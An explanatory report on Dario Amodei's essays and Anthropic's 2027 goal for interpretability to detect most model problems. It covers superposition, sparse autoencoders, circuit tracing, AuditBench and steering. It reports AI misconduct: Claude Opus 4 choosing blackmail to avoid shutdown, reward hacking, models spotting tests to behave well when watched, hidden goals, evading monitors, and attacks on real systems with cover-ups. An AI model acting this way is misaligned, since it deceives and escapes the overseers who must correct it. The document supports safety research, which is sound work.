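# The claims behind TechCrunch's coverage of Dario Amodei's essays and warnings

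## Amodei's essays and the ideas they rely on

In April 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch published an article under the headline *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models by 2027*. The account given here rests on the essays of that chief executive, Dario Amodei, and on other reporting, not on the text of TechCrunch's article. Amodei trained as a biophysicist and led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. He then co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he has set out both his hopes and his fears for AI in long essays on his own website:

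- October 2024: *Machines of Loving Grace*, on the good that AI could do if people manage its risks.
- April 2025: *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the essay behind the TechCrunch headline. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output, and Anthropic's goal was that it could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.
- January 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the risks.
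- June 2026: *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on the gap between the speed of AI and the speed of political institutions.
- September 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow the rate at which companies make their models more capable.
- November 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which includes proposed principles for AI legislation.

TechCrunch also covered the last of these, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) shows. Lotz (2026) reported on it for Axios on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

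### Machines of Loving Grace

The 2024 essay is about what happens after "powerful AI" exists. Amodei prefers that term to the more common AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and then set timing aside.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which he repeated in full in January 2026, describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use whatever a person working remotely can, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained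 it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or in teams. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei believes that such a country would add more than a little, but that it would not transform the world in days, since somebody would still have to build the hardware and wait for the experiments. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, where the marginal return to labour or land is what one more unit of it brings in. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

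Several things limit how much intelligence can speed up progress. Cells divide at their own pace, animal experiments can take months, and human ones often take years. Good data is scarce. Some systems are so complex that extra intelligence barely helps to predict them. Amodei's example is chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every week, measurements a thousand times more exact extend the forecast by only three weeks. Amodei also counts legal requirements on clinical trials, patients' habits and governments' behaviour as limits that a well-behaved AI would respect even where they are inefficient. Physical laws are absolute, but he thinks the other limits can loosen over time because intelligence can find ways around them, for instance by designing a cell experiment that replaces one on live animals. The forecasts therefore depend on how fast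 those limits loosen.

Amodei applies this reasoning to five areas, and his confidence falls as he moves away from the laboratory:

1. Biology and physical health, where he expects the most.
2. Neuroscience and mental health. He expects the same acceleration here, and cures or much better treatments for most mental illness.
3. Economic development and poverty. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, and corruption and weak institutions stand in the way of closing that gap. Amodei is hopeful here but "not as confident".
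4. Peace and governance. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy by its nature, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to secure a lead in AI and to share the benefits with countries that join it.
5. Work and meaning. Amodei thinks people can find meaning in things that a machine does better, but he has no settled answer to how they will earn a living.

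The biology section contains most of the argument. Amodei predicts a "compressed 21st century", in which 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress take place in 5 to 10 years. He claims that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living systems or intervening in them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He then argues that a shortage of talent limits the number of these discoveries, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the immune system of bacteria, for example, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Amodei also notes that the successful projects were often scrappy side efforts, which he takes as evidence that repeated success reflects skill rather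 than money and equipment. Since many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, a large number of capable researchers could pursue them in parallel.

Amodei therefore estimates a tenfold speed-up. He doesn't predict a hundredfold one because experiments need several rounds, each with a delay that more intelligence cannot remove. Clinical trials worry him less than one might expect. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and a small benefit is hard to tell from chance. Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. Drugs that work very well would pass faster, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID did in nine months.

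Amodei's estimate is a reasoned guess, and he presents it as one. He gives no count to support the figures of one discovery a year and half of all progress, and everything later in his argument depends on them.

### The lifespan forecast

Amodei expects the human lifespan to double in the compressed century, to about 150 years. Coombes's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes a passage in which he says people might then reach "escape velocity", with medicine adding years fast enough that most people alive today could live as long as they want. Amodei adds that biology may not permit this.

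Amodei explained his reasoning at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. If AI can fit a century of biology into 5 to 10 years, and human scientists working unaided would double the lifespan in a century, then the doubling could come within 5 to 10 years. The conclusion follows if both assumptions hold. For the second, Amodei extrapolates from the historical trend, and he grants in a footnote that slowing ageing differs from curing diseases.

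Niko McCarty, a writer at the science publisher Asimov Press, doubts that progress will be this fast. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, he argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational". Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into a cell, a step in most molecular biology experiments, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, still has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows, and nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work inside it without trying. The price of making DNA fell 200-fold in 25 years but has been flat or rising since 2020. McCarty thinks automation will not remove all these bottlenecks soon. He cites a London laboratory that took six months to discover that a project was failing because a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket. Ageing is an especially hard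 case because it unfolds over a whole lifetime.

Amodei had already answered part of this in the essay. Many biologists say that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. He replies that powerful AI would instead be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them, through robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. It would also invent new methods of measurement, which is much of what McCarty asks for. The two agree on what the bottlenecks are, and McCarty quotes Amodei's own list, but they differ on how much of the resulting delay a brilliant researcher could remove within a decade.

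For most diseases that is an open question, but for lifespan the reply is weaker. Showing directly that a treatment lets people live to 150 means waiting until they do. A reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurable sign that stands in for years lived, would be faster. Amodei hopes that AI will speed up the testing of such treatments. He also concedes in a footnote that humanity might double the lifespan within the 5 to 10 years and not yet know it, so nobody could check this forecast by its deadline.

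Others find him too cautious. In a GreaterWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, commenters asked why AI would stop at slightly above the best humans. A much smarter system might build robots or molecular machines that run experiments ten times faster, which would also shorten the delays that Amodei treats as fixed. Amodei had considered something similar, writing that AI will probably help to build better AI but that factors other than intelligence will limit what that achieves. One commenter answered that it is hard to be confident that no bottleneck can be sped up or avoided when more labour would go into the problem than civilisation has put into it so far. Neither side has much evidence, because the case they are arguing about has no precedent.

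In September 2026 Amodei restated the hope in a slightly different form, saying that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". He was now counting from the present, whereas in 2024 he had counted from the arrival of powerful AI. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes a post in which he said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

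### Looking inside a model

Interpretability has a small part in the 2024 essay. Amodei hoped it would help neuroscientists understand brains and might let people check an AI used in the courts for hidden bias. Six months later he published a separate essay on interpretability.

Language models are hard to understand partly because of how developers make them. A programmer who writes a tipping button into a delivery app knows why the button is there, but nobody writes the inner workings of a language model. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Engineers choose a model's general design, data and training method, and training then sets billions of numbers, which have no labels to show what they do.

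Olah was among the first to try to explain systematically what the numbers inside a model do. This kind of work grew into a field called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a model's internal computation into parts and explain how they work together. The obvious part to start with is the neuron, a small unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight set during training, adds up the results, and passes on a signal. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studied image models and found neurons with clear meanings. For example, some neurons fired in response to wheels, and another fired in response to cars, partly because it received signals from wheel neurons in an earlier layer.

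Researchers at Anthropic began applying the method to language models in 2021 and soon ran into trouble. A few neurons stood for a single word or concept, but the vast majority fired for a mix of unrelated ones. This is called superposition, where the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts.

A simple example with two neurons shows how this can work. Their joint activity can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet, with one neuron's signal running left to right and the other's running up and down. Three concepts each get an arrow, 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, measuring along its arrow gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −½. Ignoring the negative readings leaves the right concept, even though there are three concepts and only two neurons. If two concepts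 occur together, each reads only ½, and if all three do, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The method therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once, which is usually true of language. A sentence about tax law, for example, seldom involves bridges or jazz. With thousands of neurons, there is room for far more arrows that barely interfere with one another, but a person who looks at one neuron at a time will see only a mixture of concepts.

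The way out came from signal processing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It takes the list *x* of neuron signals at some point in the model and rewrites it as a sum,

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed combination of neurons (an arrow, in the toy case), and each *f* is the strength of that combination at a given moment. There are usually many more combinations than neurons. Training reduces the error of the sum and, in the common version, also reduces a penalty proportional to *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …, with no *f* below zero. The penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero, which is what "sparse" means here. The procedure doesn't measure meaning, but when researchers looked at which texts activated a given combination, they often found a concept that a person could recognise. They call such a pattern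 of activity a feature. Some features are subtle, such as the ones Amodei mentions for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating" and for musical genres that express discontent.

In work published in 2024, Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. That was too many for people to read through, so they had an AI system examine and describe them. Amodei believes that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. He does not explain this estimate, but if it is about right, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the total.

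One way to test a description of a feature is to change the feature and see how the model behaves. Anthropic's researchers did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its strength, the model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature helped produce the model's words and wasn't just active when the topic came up.

To follow a line of reasoning, researchers need to know how one feature leads to another, as well as what the features are. A group of connected features that carries out a step of the reasoning is called a circuit. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, dates Anthropic's two papers on the subject to March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay. His example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A circuit for "located within" lets the Dallas feature trigger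 a Texas feature. Another circuit then lets Texas and "capital" together trigger Austin. The Texas step is interesting because a model could have given the same answer by memorising that Dallas goes with Austin.

*Circuit Tracing*, one of the two papers, describes how researchers trace such a path through a "replacement model" rather than the original. They build it by swapping certain layers, called multi-layer perceptrons, for a component trained to imitate those layers using more interpretable parts. Then they trace which parts influence which for one particular prompt, and draw the result as a graph. The graph is evidence about the imitation, so researchers have to check it against the original model. The graph also leaves out the computations of the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another.

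The same methods showed a model planning ahead for a rhyme while it wrote poetry, and using shared concepts across languages. But researchers had found only a small number of these circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

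## What the 2027 interpretability goal says and the argument for it

Amodei states the goal in a single sentence of *The Urgency of Interpretability*, as part of an appeal for more research. He writes that Anthropic is "doubling down on interpretability" and wants by 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He does not define these terms or propose a way to check whether the company has met the goal.

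The goal is to "detect" problems, which means having methods for looking inside a model and showing that something is wrong with it. Meeting the goal wouldn't require explaining the whole model, or even repairing the fault. A doctor can likewise find a tumour on a scan without knowing everything about the patient's body or being able to cure the disease.

"Opening the black box", as in TechCrunch's headline, suggests something bigger than the 2027 goal. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot. Amodei uses the phrase to describe Olah's attempt to open the box "and understand all its pieces", and he sets no date for that. Such full understanding was a long way off in April 2025, when most of the concepts in even one model were still unmapped. Some researchers have since stopped aiming for it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by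 Smith, Neel Nanda and other colleagues, reports that their team at Google DeepMind moved during 2025 from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems on which it can measure progress.

Amodei also makes a forecast that is separate from the goal. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years of April 2025, so between 2030 and 2035, interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems "in even very advanced AI". He calls this an "MRI for AI". He hopes that such a scan would find tendencies to deceive or seek power, gaps in a model's safeguards, and its overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, try to fix the problems they found, and scan it again. Scans would also be a formal part of testing the most capable models before release.

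Anthropic aims to detect most problems by 2027, but its chief executive expects a dependable scanner in 2030 at the earliest. This may be partly because the scanner would do more and would work on more advanced models. The 2027 date is also a goal rather than a prediction, and companies often set targets that they may miss.

### What would count as meeting the goal

Each part of the wording leaves room for different readings:

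- "Problems" could cover only misalignment, a model's tendency to act in ways its developers did not intend. It could also cover weak safeguards, hidden bias and plain mistakes.
- "Most" could refer to the number of problems or to their share of the total danger. A tool that finds nine harmless quirks and misses a tendency to sabotage its developers' work has found most of the problems.
- "Reliably" could mean that the tool seldom misses a problem, or that it seldom raises a false alarm.
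- "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. That gave Anthropic about 20 months or about 32.

Amodei also leaves open which models count, and whether interpretability has to find the problems alone or may work alongside other tests.

Much depends on these choices. Suppose that researchers plant 20 flaws in a set of models and run a detection tool on them. They also run it on 200 checks where there is nothing to find.

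| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Clean check | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 34 | 186 | 220 |

The tool finds 14 of the 20 flaws (70%) and raises a false alarm in 20 of the 200 clean checks (10%). Only 14 of its 34 alarms (41%) are real.

This tool finds "most" of the problems, but whether it does so "reliably" depends on what developers use it for. If engineers follow up every alarm with other tests, finding 14 flaws is well worth 34 investigations. The six missed flaws matter more if a company releases a model because the tool raised no alarm, since the only dangerous flaw could be among them.

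The 41% also depends on how common flaws are. In the example, about one check in 11 involves a flaw. If it were one in 100, then 1,000 checks would include 10 flaws. The same tool would find 7 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. Nobody knows how many flaws a real model has. Researchers can measure the detection rate only on flaws they know about, usually because they planted them, and those may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

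The tool therefore meets a loose reading of the goal but not a strict one. Anthropic could settle the matter by specifying in advance a set of problems, the detection rate it requires, and the false-alarm rate it will accept.

### The argument for the goal

Amodei's case for interpretability has five steps:

1. Developers grow models rather than design them, so nobody knows in detail why a model does what it does.
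2. Without a way to look inside, developers cannot rule out deception or misuse.
3. Recent progress makes it plausible that researchers will learn to look inside.
4. Powerful AI may arrive before they do.
5. Research should therefore speed up, and governments should try to buy it more time.

Amodei calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth* (Tech Policy Press), accepts that this is accurate about the inner workings of a model's connected neurons. But he thinks the industry uses the phrase "black box" to make its products seem more mysterious than they are. He argues that people know in general how language models work: the models associate words with one another and produce text that fits the prompt.

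Salvaggio's main example is a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that the engineer was cheating on a spouse. The test left the model two options, blackmail or shutdown, and 84% of its responses described blackmail. Salvaggio sees this as a model simply continuing a story that the researchers had written for it, not as moral reasoning.

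That may be right, but it doesn't solve the safety problem. A developer can't use a general account of how models produce text to predict whether the figure will be 84% or 5%, or whether the model would do the same in a real office. In January 2026, Amodei answered a similar criticism, that such experiments entrap the model, by saying that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers notice only afterwards. In one experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on real production tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways.

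Salvaggio has a better point about transparency, which he separates from interpretability. Companies could publish their training data, their criteria for selecting it, and the hidden instructions they give their models. Outsiders cannot see these things because the companies choose not to publish them, and no advance in interpretability would change that.

### Why behaviour may not be enough

Developers look for deception by talking to a model, which Amodei compares to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be useful, but a model that lies well gives the same ones as an honest model, so any difference between the two would be in their internal workings.

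Anthropic has since found evidence that supports this step. Amodei reported in January 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised that it was being tested in some of its pre-release tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal activity to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, the model became more misaligned. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. In principle, interpretability could also help developers work out what a model would do in situations they cannot stage.

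In the 2025 essay, Amodei also made the related claim that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in "truly real-world scenarios", because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. That claim has held up poorly, and some readers objected to it at once. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had struck them as power-seeking in 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 already had a reputation for lying to users and for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task.

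The two sides were partly talking about different things. In a footnote, Amodei had granted that models sometimes did something like cheating on a test, and that they could deceive people in somewhat artificial experiments. He had not seen a general tendency to deceive people in order to gain power. The readers' examples did not show such a tendency either, but they did show that deception had already occurred outside the laboratory. By January 2026 Amodei saw "ample evidence" that AI systems are hard to control, and he listed deception, blackmail and scheming among the observed behaviours.

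The argument about misuse is weaker. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers have tried to prevent. A huge number of jailbreaks are possible, and developers learn about each one only when somebody finds it. Amodei hoped that people who could see inside a model might systematically block all of them and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Blocking jailbreaks would not prevent misuse of models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

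Anthropic has since relied on classifiers as another defence against biological weapons. These are separate programs that detect and block dangerous outputs. In January 2026, Amodei described them as highly robust and said they made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. A classifier can block instructions for making a weapon because the danger is in the text, but it helps less against a deceptive model, whose answers may look good.

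### Interpretability as a test set

Amodei argues in a footnote that if interpretability is to catch a deceptive model, developers must not train the model to pass the scan. He compares this to the way researchers train a system on one set of examples, the training set, and check it on another that they have held back, the test set. A system trained on the test examples may have memorised the answers, so a high score shows very little. Amodei wants the usual methods of teaching a model good behaviour to serve as the training set and interpretability as the test set.

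He draws two rules from this. One is that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on its features or circuits. If they penalised a model whenever a deception feature became active, the model might become honest, or it might keep deceiving people while representing the deception in a way the tool does not detect. The feature would stop activating in both cases, so developers could no longer tell which had happened.

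The other rule is to avoid using the scan too many times in one production run. Each time developers change the training because of a result, a little information about the test leaks into the training. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, all with the same serious flaw, and releases the first one that passes. If the tool in the earlier example catches the flaw 70% of the time, independently for each version, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Choosing between versions in this way has much the same effect as training the model against the scan.

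This weakens the comparison with medicine, because a doctor can repeat an MRI as often as the treatment requires without the tumour adapting to the scanner. Amodei still recommended a "back-and-forth process" between training and interpretability in January 2026, so the two uses conflict. The advice in his footnote amounts to limiting the number of scans, but he does not say how many are safe.

### Whether researchers can succeed

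In April 2025 Amodei felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He was encouraged by the work on circuits and by an experiment in which colleagues planted a flaw in a model and several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He pointed out that a year earlier researchers could not trace a model's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it.

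A commentary published the next month, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), looks at a longer stretch of history and finds a series of disappointments:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. In 2020 researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set layers of the model to random values.
- In 2021 researchers thought they had found what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to. When they tried a different dataset, the pattern vanished.
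- In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a large model, Chinchilla, that seemed to perform one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving them lower priority.

The commentary also argues that explaining a large model neuron by neuron may be as hopeless as forecasting the weather by following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind has to leave out almost all of that information. It will tend to leave out the rare cases, where much of the danger lies.

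This is a good argument against expecting full understanding, but detecting flaws doesn't require summarizing a whole model in a paragraph. AI Frontiers itself favours representation engineering, a method that looks for patterns across many neurons and can strengthen or suppress traits such as honesty. It also notes that a real MRI shows blood flow in the brain and cannot trace thoughts neuron by neuron, so an "MRI for AI" might not need to either. The point about rare cases does apply to the 2027 goal, though, because a flaw that appears once in a million conversations is the kind that developers need help to find.

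Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, is pessimistic for another reason. He argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) that interpretability is worth having as one of several defences, but that no current approach will give highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems. A tool might find signs of deception, but finding none is only weak evidence that a model is honest, because researchers cannot know whether they have understood enough of the model. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda may be right even if Anthropic meets its goal, because Anthropic could detect most problems and still fall far short of that standard.

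### The race, and how to buy time

Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". In 2025 he thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how such systems work. If a dependable scanner takes until 2030 to 2035, powerful AI could arrive three to nine years before it. The gap may be smaller, since 2026 and 2027 were his earliest dates, but in January 2026 he still thought powerful AI could be only one or two years away. The 2027 goal makes more sense given these dates, because developers might need the tools around then, whether or not research is on course to supply them.

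Amodei made three proposals for closing the gap:

1. More people should work on interpretability. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, and warned them that Anthropic would try to use it to win customers in industries that need explanations, such as mortgage lending. He also wanted more academics to join, since much of the work does not need huge computers.
2. Governments should adopt light-touch rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He opposed making the scans compulsory, because the methods were so new that nobody knew what a law should require.
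3. The United States should keep its export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. He thought that well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could "spend" part of it on making interpretability work before they built truly powerful AI.

In June 2026, Amodei called for binding rules on top of the transparency laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed with Anthropic's support. Independent testers would have to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He also wanted export controls expanded and tightened.

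A lead of one or two years would not cover a gap of three to nine years, so the plan needs faster research. It also needs companies willing to use up their lead. Amodei doubted that they would, even within democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. He compared attempting a slowdown to stopping "a freight train with your toe". He thought only truly compelling evidence of danger might make one possible, and that this evidence would most likely come from interpretability.

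Amodei changed his mind for other reasons. He called for a slowdown in September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems that summer. People could observe both without looking inside a model. He said a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

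Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. Lotz reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can choose to wait, but six weeks is less than an eighth of a year.

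Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that even a year or two is far too short. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would need an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei regards a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They also disagree about how close researchers are to knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland does not believe they are a year or two away, even if AI does much of the research.

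## How close the goal is in December 2026

When Amodei announced the goal, his main evidence that interpretability could find problems was an exercise at Anthropic. A red team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several blue teams tried to find it. Researchers have since run much larger versions of this exercise, and companies have begun to use interpretability on the models they release. The exercises are easier to score than the work on released models because the researchers know the right answer.

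### Finding planted flaws

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the original exercise in March 2025. They used extra training to give a model a hidden goal, and researchers who did not know the goal investigated the model. Several teams found the goal, some using interpretability tools, but Amodei doesn't say how many teams took part or compare those that used the tools with those that didn't.

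Some of the methods didn't require looking inside the model. In one, the investigators had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because in that role it might reveal what it had learned to hide as an assistant. The exercise showed that people can find a planted flaw and that interpretability can help. But it involved only one model, and the teams knew there was something to find.

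*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta. The researchers trained each copy to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Half of the copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents that described it. The researchers also trained every copy not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

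The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always talk to the model it was investigating, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end it wrote ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They ran each set of tools 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

| What the agent had | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
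|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| "Honesty" steering | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the usual chat format. "Varied prompts" means a second AI model wrote many different prompts and collected the results. Without that help, the same three methods did no better than conversation.

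Honesty steering, which changes the model's internal activity to make it more truthful, made the agent's results worse. Other interpretability tools did better, but only on some models. Tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without these tools. Sparse autoencoders, the method behind the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, helped very little on any group of models.

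This is discouraging for the 2027 goal, because the tools helped least with the models that hid their behaviour best. But the agent may be part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence on its own and still not help, because the agent used it too little, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. A stronger agent might get more out of the same tools.

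Newer tools may also be better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy describes a piece of the original model's activity in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. If the description leaves out too much, the second copy fails. Agents with this tool beat the alternatives on a test that involved a deliberately misaligned model. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

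AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, the agent knows this, and nine of its ten guesses can be wrong without affecting its score. In the earlier example, where only 14 of a tool's 34 alarms were real, AuditBench would supply the row for planted flaws but not the row for clean checks.

### Why two companies changed course

In December 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In their new approach, "pragmatic interpretability", a team picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a stand-in task with a checkable answer, and tries the simplest methods first. They cite Marks's hidden-goal exercise as an example of a good task.

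The change came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had studied for much of 2024. They had judged their progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activity while using few features. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a somewhat smaller error meant for people using the tool. The researchers learned more by testing predictions that could fail. For example, they had expected a detector built from a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They still think autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

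Smith and colleagues also list obstacles to a complete explanation. Models spread concepts across several layers as well as across many neurons. The autoencoders' error shows no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may make up for it, so the experiment may not show what the first part did. Models have also begun to work through long chains of reasoning and use other software, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace. The team doesn't rule out full reverse-engineering with more time, but Nanda, one of its members, told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

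Their best example of the new approach comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had recognised some of its tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing alignment tests fell to 0%, because the model was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, which they made by comparing the model's activity on two contrasting prompts:

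*v* = (activity on a prompt that suggests a test) − (activity on a prompt that does not)

Subtracting a multiple of *v* from the model's activity during a test weakens whatever *v* represents. With this change, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers did not need to understand in detail how Sonnet 4.5 worked, and autoencoders did no better than this one pair of prompts.

This is stronger evidence for the 2027 goal than AuditBench provides, because the model was commercial and nobody had planted the problem. The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activity can have side effects and the new behaviour may be one of them. Smith and colleagues consider ruling this out a core difficulty.

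Anthropic's own interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has turned towards research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that developers may be losing another way of catching problems, which is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.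 Investigators want to know what was happening inside the models when they did this.

The change of plan does not mean Anthropic has given up on the 2027 goal, which never required a full explanation. If anything, more of the team's work is now relevant to it. But an investigation that begins after an attack explains a problem somebody has already found. To count towards the goal, the same methods would have to detect the problem in the first place.

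OpenAI already uses a simple form of interpretability in this way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose first layer consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise particular patterns in a model's internal activity. The system relies mostly on other methods, since the later layers are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

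### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, a newer way of reading a model's unwritten reasoning, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns the activity in the middle of a model into a list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

It works as follows:

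1. The researchers take the model's activity at one layer and one position in a text. This is a long list of numbers, *h*.
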